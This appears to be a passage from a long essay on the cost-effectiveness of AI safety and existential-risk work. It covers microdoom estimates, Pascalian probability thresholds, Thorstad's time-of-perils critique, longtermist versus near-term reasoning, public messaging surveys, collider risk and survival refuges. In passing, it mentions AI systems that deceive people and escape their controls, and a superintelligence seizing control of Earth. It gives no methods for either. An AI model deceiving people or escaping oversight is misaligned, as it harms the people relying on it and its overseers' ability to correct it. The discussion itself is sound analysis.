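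*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives higher estimates. It defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe and uses three simple models to estimate how many microdooms one career averts.

- In the first, expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, and every newcomer contributes equally. Each averts about 10 microdooms.
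- In the second, 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, but each newcomer adds less than the one before. The next person to join a field of 350 averts 49 microdooms. By the time the field has 10,000 people, the next would avert fewer than two.
- In the third, 350 people are already cutting the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The average is 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31.

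All three models assume that the risk from AI is above 20% and that safety work can reduce it by 10 or 20 percentage points, so their high estimates are unsurprising. But in the third model most people would achieve much less than the average, so the average can mislead. One reader of the post added that most research has little influence and that some of it would have appeared later anyway.

These doubts can be applied to the original example of 10,000 people.

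| Change to the example | Chance of making a difference | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| A: the field cuts the risk by 0.1 points instead of 1 | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| B: someone almost as good would have taken the job, so the person adds only a tenth as much | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| C: the person has the median impact instead of the average (31/286 as much) | 1 in 9 million | 870 |
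| A and B | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| A, B and C | 1 in 920 million | 9 |

The career is still the better option after any one of these changes, but the donations are better after any two. None of the changes is far-fetched. Anyone who relies on the size of the risk therefore also needs some reason to think that the field is effective and that they would be unusually useful in it.

Counting future people would justify the work even in the last row. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a 1 in 920 million chance of preserving them is worth more than 100,000 lives in expectation. But that chance is about a thousandth of Lewis's one-in-a-million benchmark. Someone who justified the work this way would be making something close to the small-probability argument, even if they had started from a 10% risk.

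### Where a Pascalian threshold might lie

In the discussion under *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky wrote that he is usually happy to drop a one-off probability of 0.1% from his calculations. He thought 10% was much too high to leave out of a major strategic decision, but said he would be uncomfortable building his life around a 10% chance. He said that if an asteroid had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would carry on with his AI work and complain loudly about the asteroid.

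A career with a one-in-a-million chance of success is far below both figures. Yudkowsky avoids the contradiction by applying his rule to large projects and whole lines of possibility, not to one person's share of them. Whether the chance is too small then depends on how much of the work people consider at once. The chances in the example above are as follows.

| Part of the effort | Chance that it makes the difference |
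|---|---|
| All 10,000 people | 1 in 100 |
| A team of 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One career | 1 in 1 million |
| One working day, if a career has 10,000 of them | 1 in 10 billion |

The career just meets Lewis's benchmark, but a single day's chance is small enough that Lewis thinks it may well be Pascalian. It would be silly to approve of the career but reject every day of work in it. Wiblin similarly objects that, under a threshold, 100 people could be justified in starting a project as a group even though each of them, considered separately, should avoid it. Lewis suggests that a chance might be large enough if at least one reasonable way of dividing up the effort puts it at one in a million or more.

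That leaves open which groupings are reasonable. Suppose an inventor's eccentric plan has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Ten thousand such inventors with unrelated plans would together have about a 1% chance, the same as the safety researchers. If belonging to a group justifies the researchers' work, it seems to justify the inventors' work too.

Asking where the probability comes from may be a better way to tell such cases apart. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that a chance becomes Pascalian only when it is too small for anyone to estimate meaningfully. If humanity's future were safe unless one particular person won the lottery, worrying about that would not be Pascalian, because the odds of winning are known. By this standard, the one-in-a-million career is still open to doubt, because the figure comes from dividing a guess about the whole field by 10,000,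 which does not make the guess more reliable.

Other writers apply a threshold to the risk itself, or reject thresholds altogether. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* says that people should think again before they dismiss any risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a mugging. It also argues that people use the label "Pascal's wager" selectively. Nobody applies it to the worry that the war in Ukraine might turn nuclear, perhaps because that worry doesn't oblige most people to change their lives. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* includes the option of strict expected-value maximisation, which doesn't treat muggings as a separate category and rejects a bet only when its expected value is poor.

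A reader of that post proposed a reversed version of the mugging, in which a stranger claims to own the apples in a public park and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if anyone picks one. Somebody who ignores muggers' promises should presumably ignore this threat too and eat the apples. But the same policy would let a laboratory ignore a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic, which most people would find much harder to accept. Anyone who dismisses such small chances of preventing a disaster therefore has to explain why a laboratory should worry about an equally small chance of causing one.

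### Work that could make things worse

The career example assumes that safety work helps. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who suggested that warnings about AI may have contributed to the founding of the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up progress. The speaker did not say this was clearly bad, but thought that people in effective altruism had paid it too little attention. The same post quotes advice from 2020 that very good machine learning engineers should consider working for those two companies. An engineer who took that advice might have made the companies' systems safer, more powerful, or both.

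In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider whether successful safety measures could increase the danger by letting AI become more powerful before it fails, much as better equipment lets a climber fall from a greater height. Their argument depends on the assumption that AI will eventually fail. It is much weaker if safety work can prevent the failure or make it less harmful.

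Any expected harm has to be subtracted from the 8,000 lives in the career example. Suppose a career either lowers or raises the risk by one in a million. If it has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm, the expected net benefit is 20% of 8,000, or 1,600 lives. If the chance of helping is 51%, the net benefit is 160 lives, the same number the donor would save. At 50% it is zero, and below that the person would do better to stay out of the field.

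People who already work on AI safety may not be the best judges of whether their work is more likely to reduce risk than increase it. In a discussion titled *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, where s-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale, one contributor who had spent a long time in the field admitted that such people are probably biased towards thinking that their work helps. These mistakes may not cancel out across the field, because its members read the same arguments and often follow the same advice. If 10,000 people were all wrong in the same way and raised the risk from 10% to 11%, the expected number of deaths would rise by 80 million.

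## Whether a high risk makes reducing it more or less valuable

Many longtermists believe that existential risk is high and that reducing it would do astronomically more good than anything else. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the first belief often weakens the case for the second, even though a likely disaster is usually more worth preventing than an unlikely one. If humanity escapes one catastrophe but is just as likely to suffer another in the next century, its future will probably be short, and a short future is worth less than a long one.

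### A future with constant risk

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same probability of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, including this century, is therefore

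v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of a given proportional cut doesn't depend on r, because when r doubles, the cut is twice as likely to save humanity but the future it saves is half as long. The table shows the value of a 10% cut, in centuries.

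| Risk per century | Value of the future | This century's risk after the cut | Value after the cut | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 18% | 0.82 × 5 = 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.9% | 0.991 × 100 = 99.1 | 0.1 |

Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's value. Assuming a proportional cut may also overstate the value of reducing a high risk, because going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. If the same effort removes one percentage point whatever the starting risk, the gain is 0.01 × v/r. That is one century's value when the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of that when the risk is 20%.

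At 10 billion lives per century, a tenth of a century is still worth a billion lives, but the value is no longer astronomical. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a $100 donation to AI safety has a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, survival is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, so the donation saves 0.05 lives in expectation. That is twice as many as the same donation would save if spent on mosquito nets, but far below their main estimate of a trillion lives.

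Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one. *High risk, low reward* considers cases where each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, to its square, or to its cube. Cubic growth could happen if humanity settled space in every direction at a steady speed. Here is the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk in each case, as a multiple of the present century's value.

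| How value grows | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth makes the work more valuable, but far more so for those who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high. Assuming that today's work lowers the risk in all future centuries also adds little value for those who think the risk is high. Without growth, permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century, though cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries.

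A reader of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that growth could be much faster at first, because a civilisation that used most of the sun's energy might produce more than a billion times as much value per century as ours. If that began next century, cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth about 80 million times the value of the present century, even if the risk stayed at 20% per century. Reducing a high risk can therefore have astronomical value if the expansion comes soon enough, but that requires space settlement or digital minds on a vast scale within a few generations.

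### If the danger passes

Pessimists can also defend the astronomical value of reducing existential risk by arguing that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Philosophers call this hypothesis the time of perils. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation enters a dangerous period when it invents technologies that can destroy it, and becomes much safer if it learns to control them.

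Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or the value of 1,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds the value of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 centuries, 200 times as much as the same cut would add if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century.

That figure depends on how soon the danger ends and how safe the world then becomes. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, people who survive this one still have to survive N − 1 more to reach the safer period, so each extra century reduces the gain by about 20%. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of the same 10% cut in this century's risk.

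| Centuries of 20% risk | 1% risk afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares a person facing a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one facing a 20% chance of dying on each day of a year. The first should do a lot to stay alive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

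### Reasons to expect a safer future

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the danger to pass quickly, and finds none of them strong enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its technology. Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen or why it would lower the risk by so much. One virtue Ord hopes humanity will acquire is unity. A world government would care about everyone's survival, while a national government may care only about its own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would care about at most 20 times as many people as each of their governments does. The pessimists need the risk to fall by a much larger factor.

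Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more precise mechanism. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

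Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up less than a thousandth of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had already taken control of the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but humanity won't have them for many millennia.

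Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI will end the danger, which he says is too complicated to address in the same paper. This is a large omission, because many people who expect a safer future rely on that argument. Shulman makes it in a 2022 comment, reproduced in the forum's entry on the *Duration of the time of perils*. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat biological threats, well-behaved AI to block dangerous AI, and AI police to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a stable state if it survives the next few centuries. If he is right, the future is worth at least half as much as it would be if safety were certain. However, these are brief predictions about technologies that nobody has built, and a system that could enforce bans for billions of years could also lock in a terrible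 policy.

Other readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to assuming constant risk on statistical grounds. A civilisation that has survived 79 more centuries was probably never in great danger, so it should expect the 80th to be fairly safe. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Our estimate for this century is then about 10%. People who survive ten centuries will have good evidence that the risk is the lower one, and their estimate for the next century will be about 2%.

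This is correct, but it doesn't restore the astronomical value. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in both the dangerous world and the safe one, so it is worth 0.1 centuries overall. Someone who multiplied the average cut in risk by the average value of survival would get about 5 centuries, because they would be combining the danger of one world with the long future of the other. Another reader of the same post warned against this mistake. The work has astronomical value only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

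### Three alleged errors in the longtermists' sums

In "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", Thorstad argues that longtermists make three errors that make existential risk work look more valuable than it is. The journal *Ethics* published the final version in 2024 as "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk".

One alleged error, which affects Bostrom's calculation, is confusing the total risk over a long period with the risk in each century. Thorstad adds that people today can't control most of the total risk, so they would need their descendants' help to reduce it. If this century carries a 10% risk, the next 100,000 centuries would have to carry none to bring the average down to one in a million per century.

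Another is to ignore all the other things that could kill everyone. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its starting level. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. Thorstad recalculates the cost per year of life, first assuming that the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, then also assuming that the money lowers biological risk only in this century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated biological risk in three ways, and the table uses the highest figure from each.

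| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk | Protecting this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, which is less than every estimate in the last column. But the bottom two rows use estimates of biological risk far below those of most pessimists. With Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics, the last column would show about $150, close to the figure for the health charities.

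The remaining alleged error is to assume that the human population will grow as large as its habitat can support. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and women in most rich countries have fewer than 2. Thorstad cites the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom's conservative estimate was 10¹⁶ lives, more than 300,000 times as many.

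Even if humanity settles other star systems, slower growth means that the risk of extinction must be lower for a longtermist project to beat a global health project. In a model by Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and the longtermist project is better if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before they move on to a star five light-years away. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century.

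All three points concern assumptions about the future, so someone who expects risk to fall and digital minds to multiply can reject them without disputing the arithmetic. Not all of them defeat the case for AI safety work, either. Kosonen found that a donation to AI safety saves as many lives as one to mosquito nets if 25 billion future people are at stake, which is within Geruso and Spears's range. But with so few future people, it can't save billions of times as many lives as the nets.

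### Whether a small chance of a safe future is enough

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concludes that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell answers in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that a hypothesis can be probably false and still account for most of the expected value. He thinks even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough, unless there is a similar chance of something equally bad. To show that the stakes are low, a critic would have to establish that the vast, safe future is vanishingly unlikely.

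The effect of a 1% chance of a safer future depends on how safe that future would be. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. The 10% cut is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.3 centuries, only about three times as much as before. If the risk would instead fall to one in a million per century, the cut is worth about 200 centuries. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* and thinks there is a fair chance that very advanced AI would practically eliminate the danger of extinction.

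This is the move that Thorstad criticises in *Epistemics* as the "nontrivial probability gambit". He points out that the version of the time of perils that produces the largest numbers combines several surprising claims:

- Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- The risk per century will become 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller.
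- It will stay that low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

Thorstad doubts that the probability of all this together is near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone can invent stories about the far future, and most of them must be very improbable because they contradict one another. For example, he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

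Chappell replied under the post that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was only an illustration for people who find the hypothesis credible. He also said that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. That seems right, since people want to avoid disasters and will keep trying to, whereas nobody is working towards the carols. But we can't infer from people's wish to survive whether the risk will fall by a factor of ten or a hundred thousand.

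A reader of *Rule high stakes in, not out* worried that anyone who gives humanity a 10% chance of lasting millions of centuries must be absurdly confident that extinction won't happen in most of those particular centuries. The reader later withdrew the objection, because the risk doesn't have to fall very quickly. If it falls in inverse proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the expected length of the future has no upper limit.

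That slow decline helps less than it seems to. Suppose the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on. Over the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is only about 58, and a 10% cut in this century's risk adds about 1.5. The total becomes infinite only when we keep counting longer and longer futures, which are less and less likely.

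*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a different objection, that preventing near-term extinction may mostly lead to futures only slightly better. In the extreme case, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. A believer in the time of perils hypothesis can answer that humanity will have a long future if it survives the dangerous period, but this assumes the hypothesis is true.

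The defence of existential risk work therefore depends on small probabilities again, even for someone who puts the risk at 20%. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion of AI safety spending would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If there is only a 1% chance that a vast, safe future would follow, the chance that the spending secures one is 1 in 10 million, which is below Lewis's benchmark of 1 in a million. For a $10,000 donation, the chance is 1 in a trillion.

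*Epistemics* adds that each use of the gambit makes the probability smaller. A defender might appeal to a 1% chance that the danger will pass, a 1% chance that the population will be enormous and a 1% chance that fanaticism is correct. Multiplied together, these give one in a million, without including the chance that the work succeeds. An expected-value maximiser can accept this if the payoff is large enough. Bentham's Bulldog, whom the post quotes, openly accepts it, arguing that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous future population would outweigh everything else.

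Longtermists who give the safe future a higher probability avoid this problem. If Shulman's 50% is right, the $1 billion has a 1 in 200,000 chance of securing the safe future, five times Lewis's benchmark. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If he is right, longtermists don't have to rely on a tiny probability of a long future, although a single donor would still have only a tiny chance of making a difference.

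### Why living people's interests are different

In Thorstad's models, existential risk work is worth less because the future it protects is shorter. This hardly matters to someone who counts only people alive today, since those people will be dead within about a century. If the risk this century is higher, more of them are likely to die in a catastrophe, so cutting that risk by a given proportion saves more lives. The table assumes that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and that later centuries are as dangerous as this one.

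| Cut in this century's risk | Starting risk | Living people saved, in expectation | Value when all generations count, in centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the risk | 1% | 8 million | 0.1 |
| 10% of the risk | 20% | 160 million | 0.1 |
| 1 percentage point | 1% | 80 million | 1 |
| 1 percentage point | 20% | 80 million | 0.05 |

If the same work removes a fixed share of the risk, it saves 20 times as many living people when the risk is 20% as when it is 1%. The recommended budgets in Jones's model, which leaves out future generations, rise with the risk for the same reason. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it saves the same number of living people whatever the starting risk.

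Other dangers reduce the benefit slightly, because a person saved from one catastrophe may die in the next. A constant 20% risk per century would take only about 4% off the expected remaining life of someone who would otherwise live another 40 years. *High risk, low reward* accepts that its arguments do little to challenge work whose benefits to living people are enough to justify its cost.

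## Which risks and projects each argument favours

If reducing existential risk is worth the cost for people alive today, counting future generations may not change what anyone should do. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that long-term thinking and thoughtful short-term thinking rarely lead to different choices in practice. The pandemic and nuclear projects that longtermists fund mostly aim to prevent disasters that could happen in the next 10 to 30 years and kill the donors themselves.

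### A one-in-a-million chance for $30 million

Alexander had to invent a case in which longtermists disagree with people who ignore future generations. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is 10% as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who ignores future generations has no reason to prefer either, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. But nobody has a sure way to lift a billion people out of poverty, and Alexander admitted he included that option only to make the two values equal.

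Alexander then tried a more realistic comparison. In a world of 7 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse saves 7,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through the best health charities would cost about $30 million. Alexander doubted that longtermists would ask for $30 million for such a small chance, partly because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small and partly because they could probably achieve much more with the money.

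One reader replied that $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction didn't seem totally implausible. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI is lower. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, $30 million has a 3 in 10 million chance, which saves about 2,100 of the 7 billion people in expectation. A donor who counts only people alive today would do more than three times as much good through the health charities, while a longtermist would still choose AI. Greaves and MacAskill meant their estimate as a minimum, so Alexander may be right about the best projects, but the agreement he describes depends on those projects being several times better than that minimum.

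### Why the agreement may not last

MacAskill replied under Alexander's post that he didn't think the two groups agreed about what was best, and that any agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs". It could end as the field gets more money or the evidence changes, so he wanted people to promote their goals rather than their current means of reaching them. Campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may only get them to replace beef with chicken. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s left environmentalists hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy. Similarly, people who join the field because AI might kill them soon could leave if AI progress slowed, instead of moving to whatever would then do most for the future. Progress hasn't slowed since 2022, so this hasn't been tested.

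He defended only the weaker form of longtermism and accepted that, at present, even the strong form usually recommends the same actions. A reader objected that almost nobody accepts the arguments about AI risk and then works on something else because future people don't matter to them. If so, persuading people of longtermism first just makes recruitment harder.

Other readers gave reasons to expect disagreement. One wrote that if the risk from AI over the next 30 years were only 1 in 1,000, a longtermist would still consider it one of the most important problems, but someone who discounted the future by 5% a year might not. Another pointed out that longtermists need the risk to fall and stay low, because otherwise humanity's future will be short. A person who cares about their own lifetime could be content with a safeguard that works for 50 years, while a longtermist might prefer to spend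 the money on international institutions that take a century to become effective.

### Which message persuades the public

Alexander also thought that "you and everyone you know might die" was a better introduction for non-philosophers than an argument about the year 30,000. MacAskill was less sure, citing tests in which the educated public reacted similarly to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three most successful messages asked for a good future for "the children of their children", but a reader noted that the other two mostly emphasised risk.

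Later survey results support Alexander's view. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,100 American adults how much they liked various terms and descriptions. Longtermism was the least popular whether people saw the term, the description or both, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. In a British survey of about 1,200 adults, AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were the most popular of the ideas tested, ahead of action on climate change. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would prefer effective giving, the second least popular idea, to longtermism. It called these pilot studies and warned that the wording could matter a great deal. Its description of longtermism mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while its description of catastrophic risk named pandemics,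 nuclear war and asteroids.

Perhaps neither message is the best way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public. Their method measures only how messages compare, so a message that came last could still persuade some people.

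A message about extinction may also work better after one about more familiar harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservative and liberal focus groups both responded well to a story that began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to AI systems that deceive people and escape their controls, and ended with catastrophe.

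People who listen to a longer argument can change their minds about the size of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard, taken before and after a talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The talk presented the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree. Shorter arguments can have less predictable effects. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, by AI Impacts, describes an informal poll whose results were so confusing that its organisers ran it four times.

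These tests bear on how to describe the work, and even an unpopular argument can be sound.

### Separating the two kinds of disagreement

The table compares three positions on five kinds of project. The first two are versions of the size-of-risk argument that differ in whose lives they count. The third, the small-probability argument, differs from the second in how it treats tiny probabilities. These differences explain why the positions can favour different projects.

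| Project | Living people only, tiny probabilities ignored | Future people too, tiny probabilities ignored | Future people too, every probability counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay an experiment with less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth | No | No | Perhaps, depending on its benefits |
| Build refuges for a few survivors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent a permanent dictatorship | Yes, like any other dictatorship | Yes, as a top priority | Yes, as a top priority |
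| Improve laws and institutions that might last forever | Only for their benefits this century | Yes, if they have a fair chance of lasting | Yes, even if they will almost certainly not last |
| Fund research with a minute chance of a vast payoff | No | No | Yes, unless something else has a higher expected value |

### Experiments that almost certainly won't destroy the Earth

Around 2000, physicists were preparing to smash gold nuclei together at Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction and consume the planet. Two teams of physicists replied that there were strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and that similar collisions had already occurred in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion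 years without destroying it.

Evidence of this kind puts an upper limit on the risk. One team's main limit was 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years. The other team's limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent, a Cambridge physicist, multiplied these limits by the 6 billion people then alive. A risk of 1 in 50 million meant 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 meant 60,000. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone should not have reassured anyone. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". But one of the teams had described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after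 Kent criticised it.

Kent stressed that a limit on the risk is different from an estimate of it. If current theory is right, the risk was exactly zero. He asked how low a limit would have to be to settle the matter without relying on theory, and based his answer on British rules on radioactive waste. These required operators to keep reducing the risk of accidents that might kill about five people until it was below one in a million per year. A catastrophe would kill about a billion times as many, so the equivalent limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent also estimated that the destruction of the Earth would prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

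Kent gets the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ by counting only living people, so most of this dispute is about probability. Someone who uses Lewis's benchmark of one in a million would want physicists to rule out a 1 in 100,000 risk but would ignore one of 1 in 50 million. Price's upper limit for an acceptable extinction risk, about 1 in 10 million, gives the same result. Someone who counts every probability would still count the smaller risk, because the expected loss at the 1 in 50 million limit is 2 billion future lives, which seems to justify a long delay for further research.

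Counting every probability doesn't always favour caution, however. Kent accepted that basic research has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and that this chance might well be greater than 10⁻¹⁵. He rejected another defence, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion per year. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He wanted society to agree on limits on acceptable risk before anyone proposed an experiment, and experts with no stake in it to join the debate.

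### Refuges and disasters with survivors

Like Parfit, longtermists think losing the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than losing any other 1%, while someone who counts only living people thinks the two losses would be about equally bad.

This affects how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%. Suppose one programme cuts the risk of nuclear war by a tenth, and another does the same for the 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics.

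| | Nuclear programme | Pandemic programme |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a disaster | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Deaths if the disaster happens | 5 billion | 8 billion |
| Living people saved, in expectation | 25 million | 24 million |
| Fall in existential risk | 0.01 points | 0.3 points |

The programmes save about the same number of living people, but the second lowers existential risk 30 times as much. Shulman and Thornley agree that a strong longtermist government would probably move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. They expect the shift to change total existential risk very little, since the best work on both would already have funding. They add that a nuclear war could make humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes, or leave worse societies in charge of the future, so longtermists have more reason to prevent one than Ord's 0.1% estimate alone would justify.

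Refuges are a clearer case. They are large, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley class them as "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1 billion, there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside it, and the survivors would then have a 50% chance of rebuilding. The refuge would save ten living people in expectation, at $100 million each, which is many times the value that US agencies put on a life. It would also have a 1 in 200 chance of preserving humanity's future. Even if only 25 billion more people would ever live, that chance is worth 125 million lives in expectation, at $8 each.

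These figures are generous to the refuge, which would be little use against a hostile superintelligence. If its chance of preserving the future were 1,000 times smaller, or 1 in 200,000, that chance would still be above Lewis's benchmark, but each of those 125,000 lives would cost $8,000, somewhat more than GiveWell's top charities. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, the cost would fall to $2. A longtermist can therefore favour refuges without relying on tiny probabilities. Their disagreement with someone who counts only living people is almost entirely about whose lives matter.

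Governments could still build refuges if citizens were willing to pay for them, and public opinion on this seems easy to change. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The proportion rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today.

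Some survival preparations may be worth funding on either view. A reader of Alexander's post suggested that someone who ignored future generations would care less about plans to feed people after a global disaster, but another replied that such plans were probably very cost-effective for people alive today. Emergency food could keep billions alive through a nuclear winter, whereas a refuge has room for only a few people.

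### Lasting tyranny

Alexander's message that "you and everyone you know might die" leaves out catastrophes that most people would survive. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, a forum post, argues that extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe that people can readily oppose without caring about the distant future. Other kinds include a permanent loss of advanced technology and the permanent entrenchment of one set of values. Most of the lasting loss from these would fall on people who aren't yet alive.

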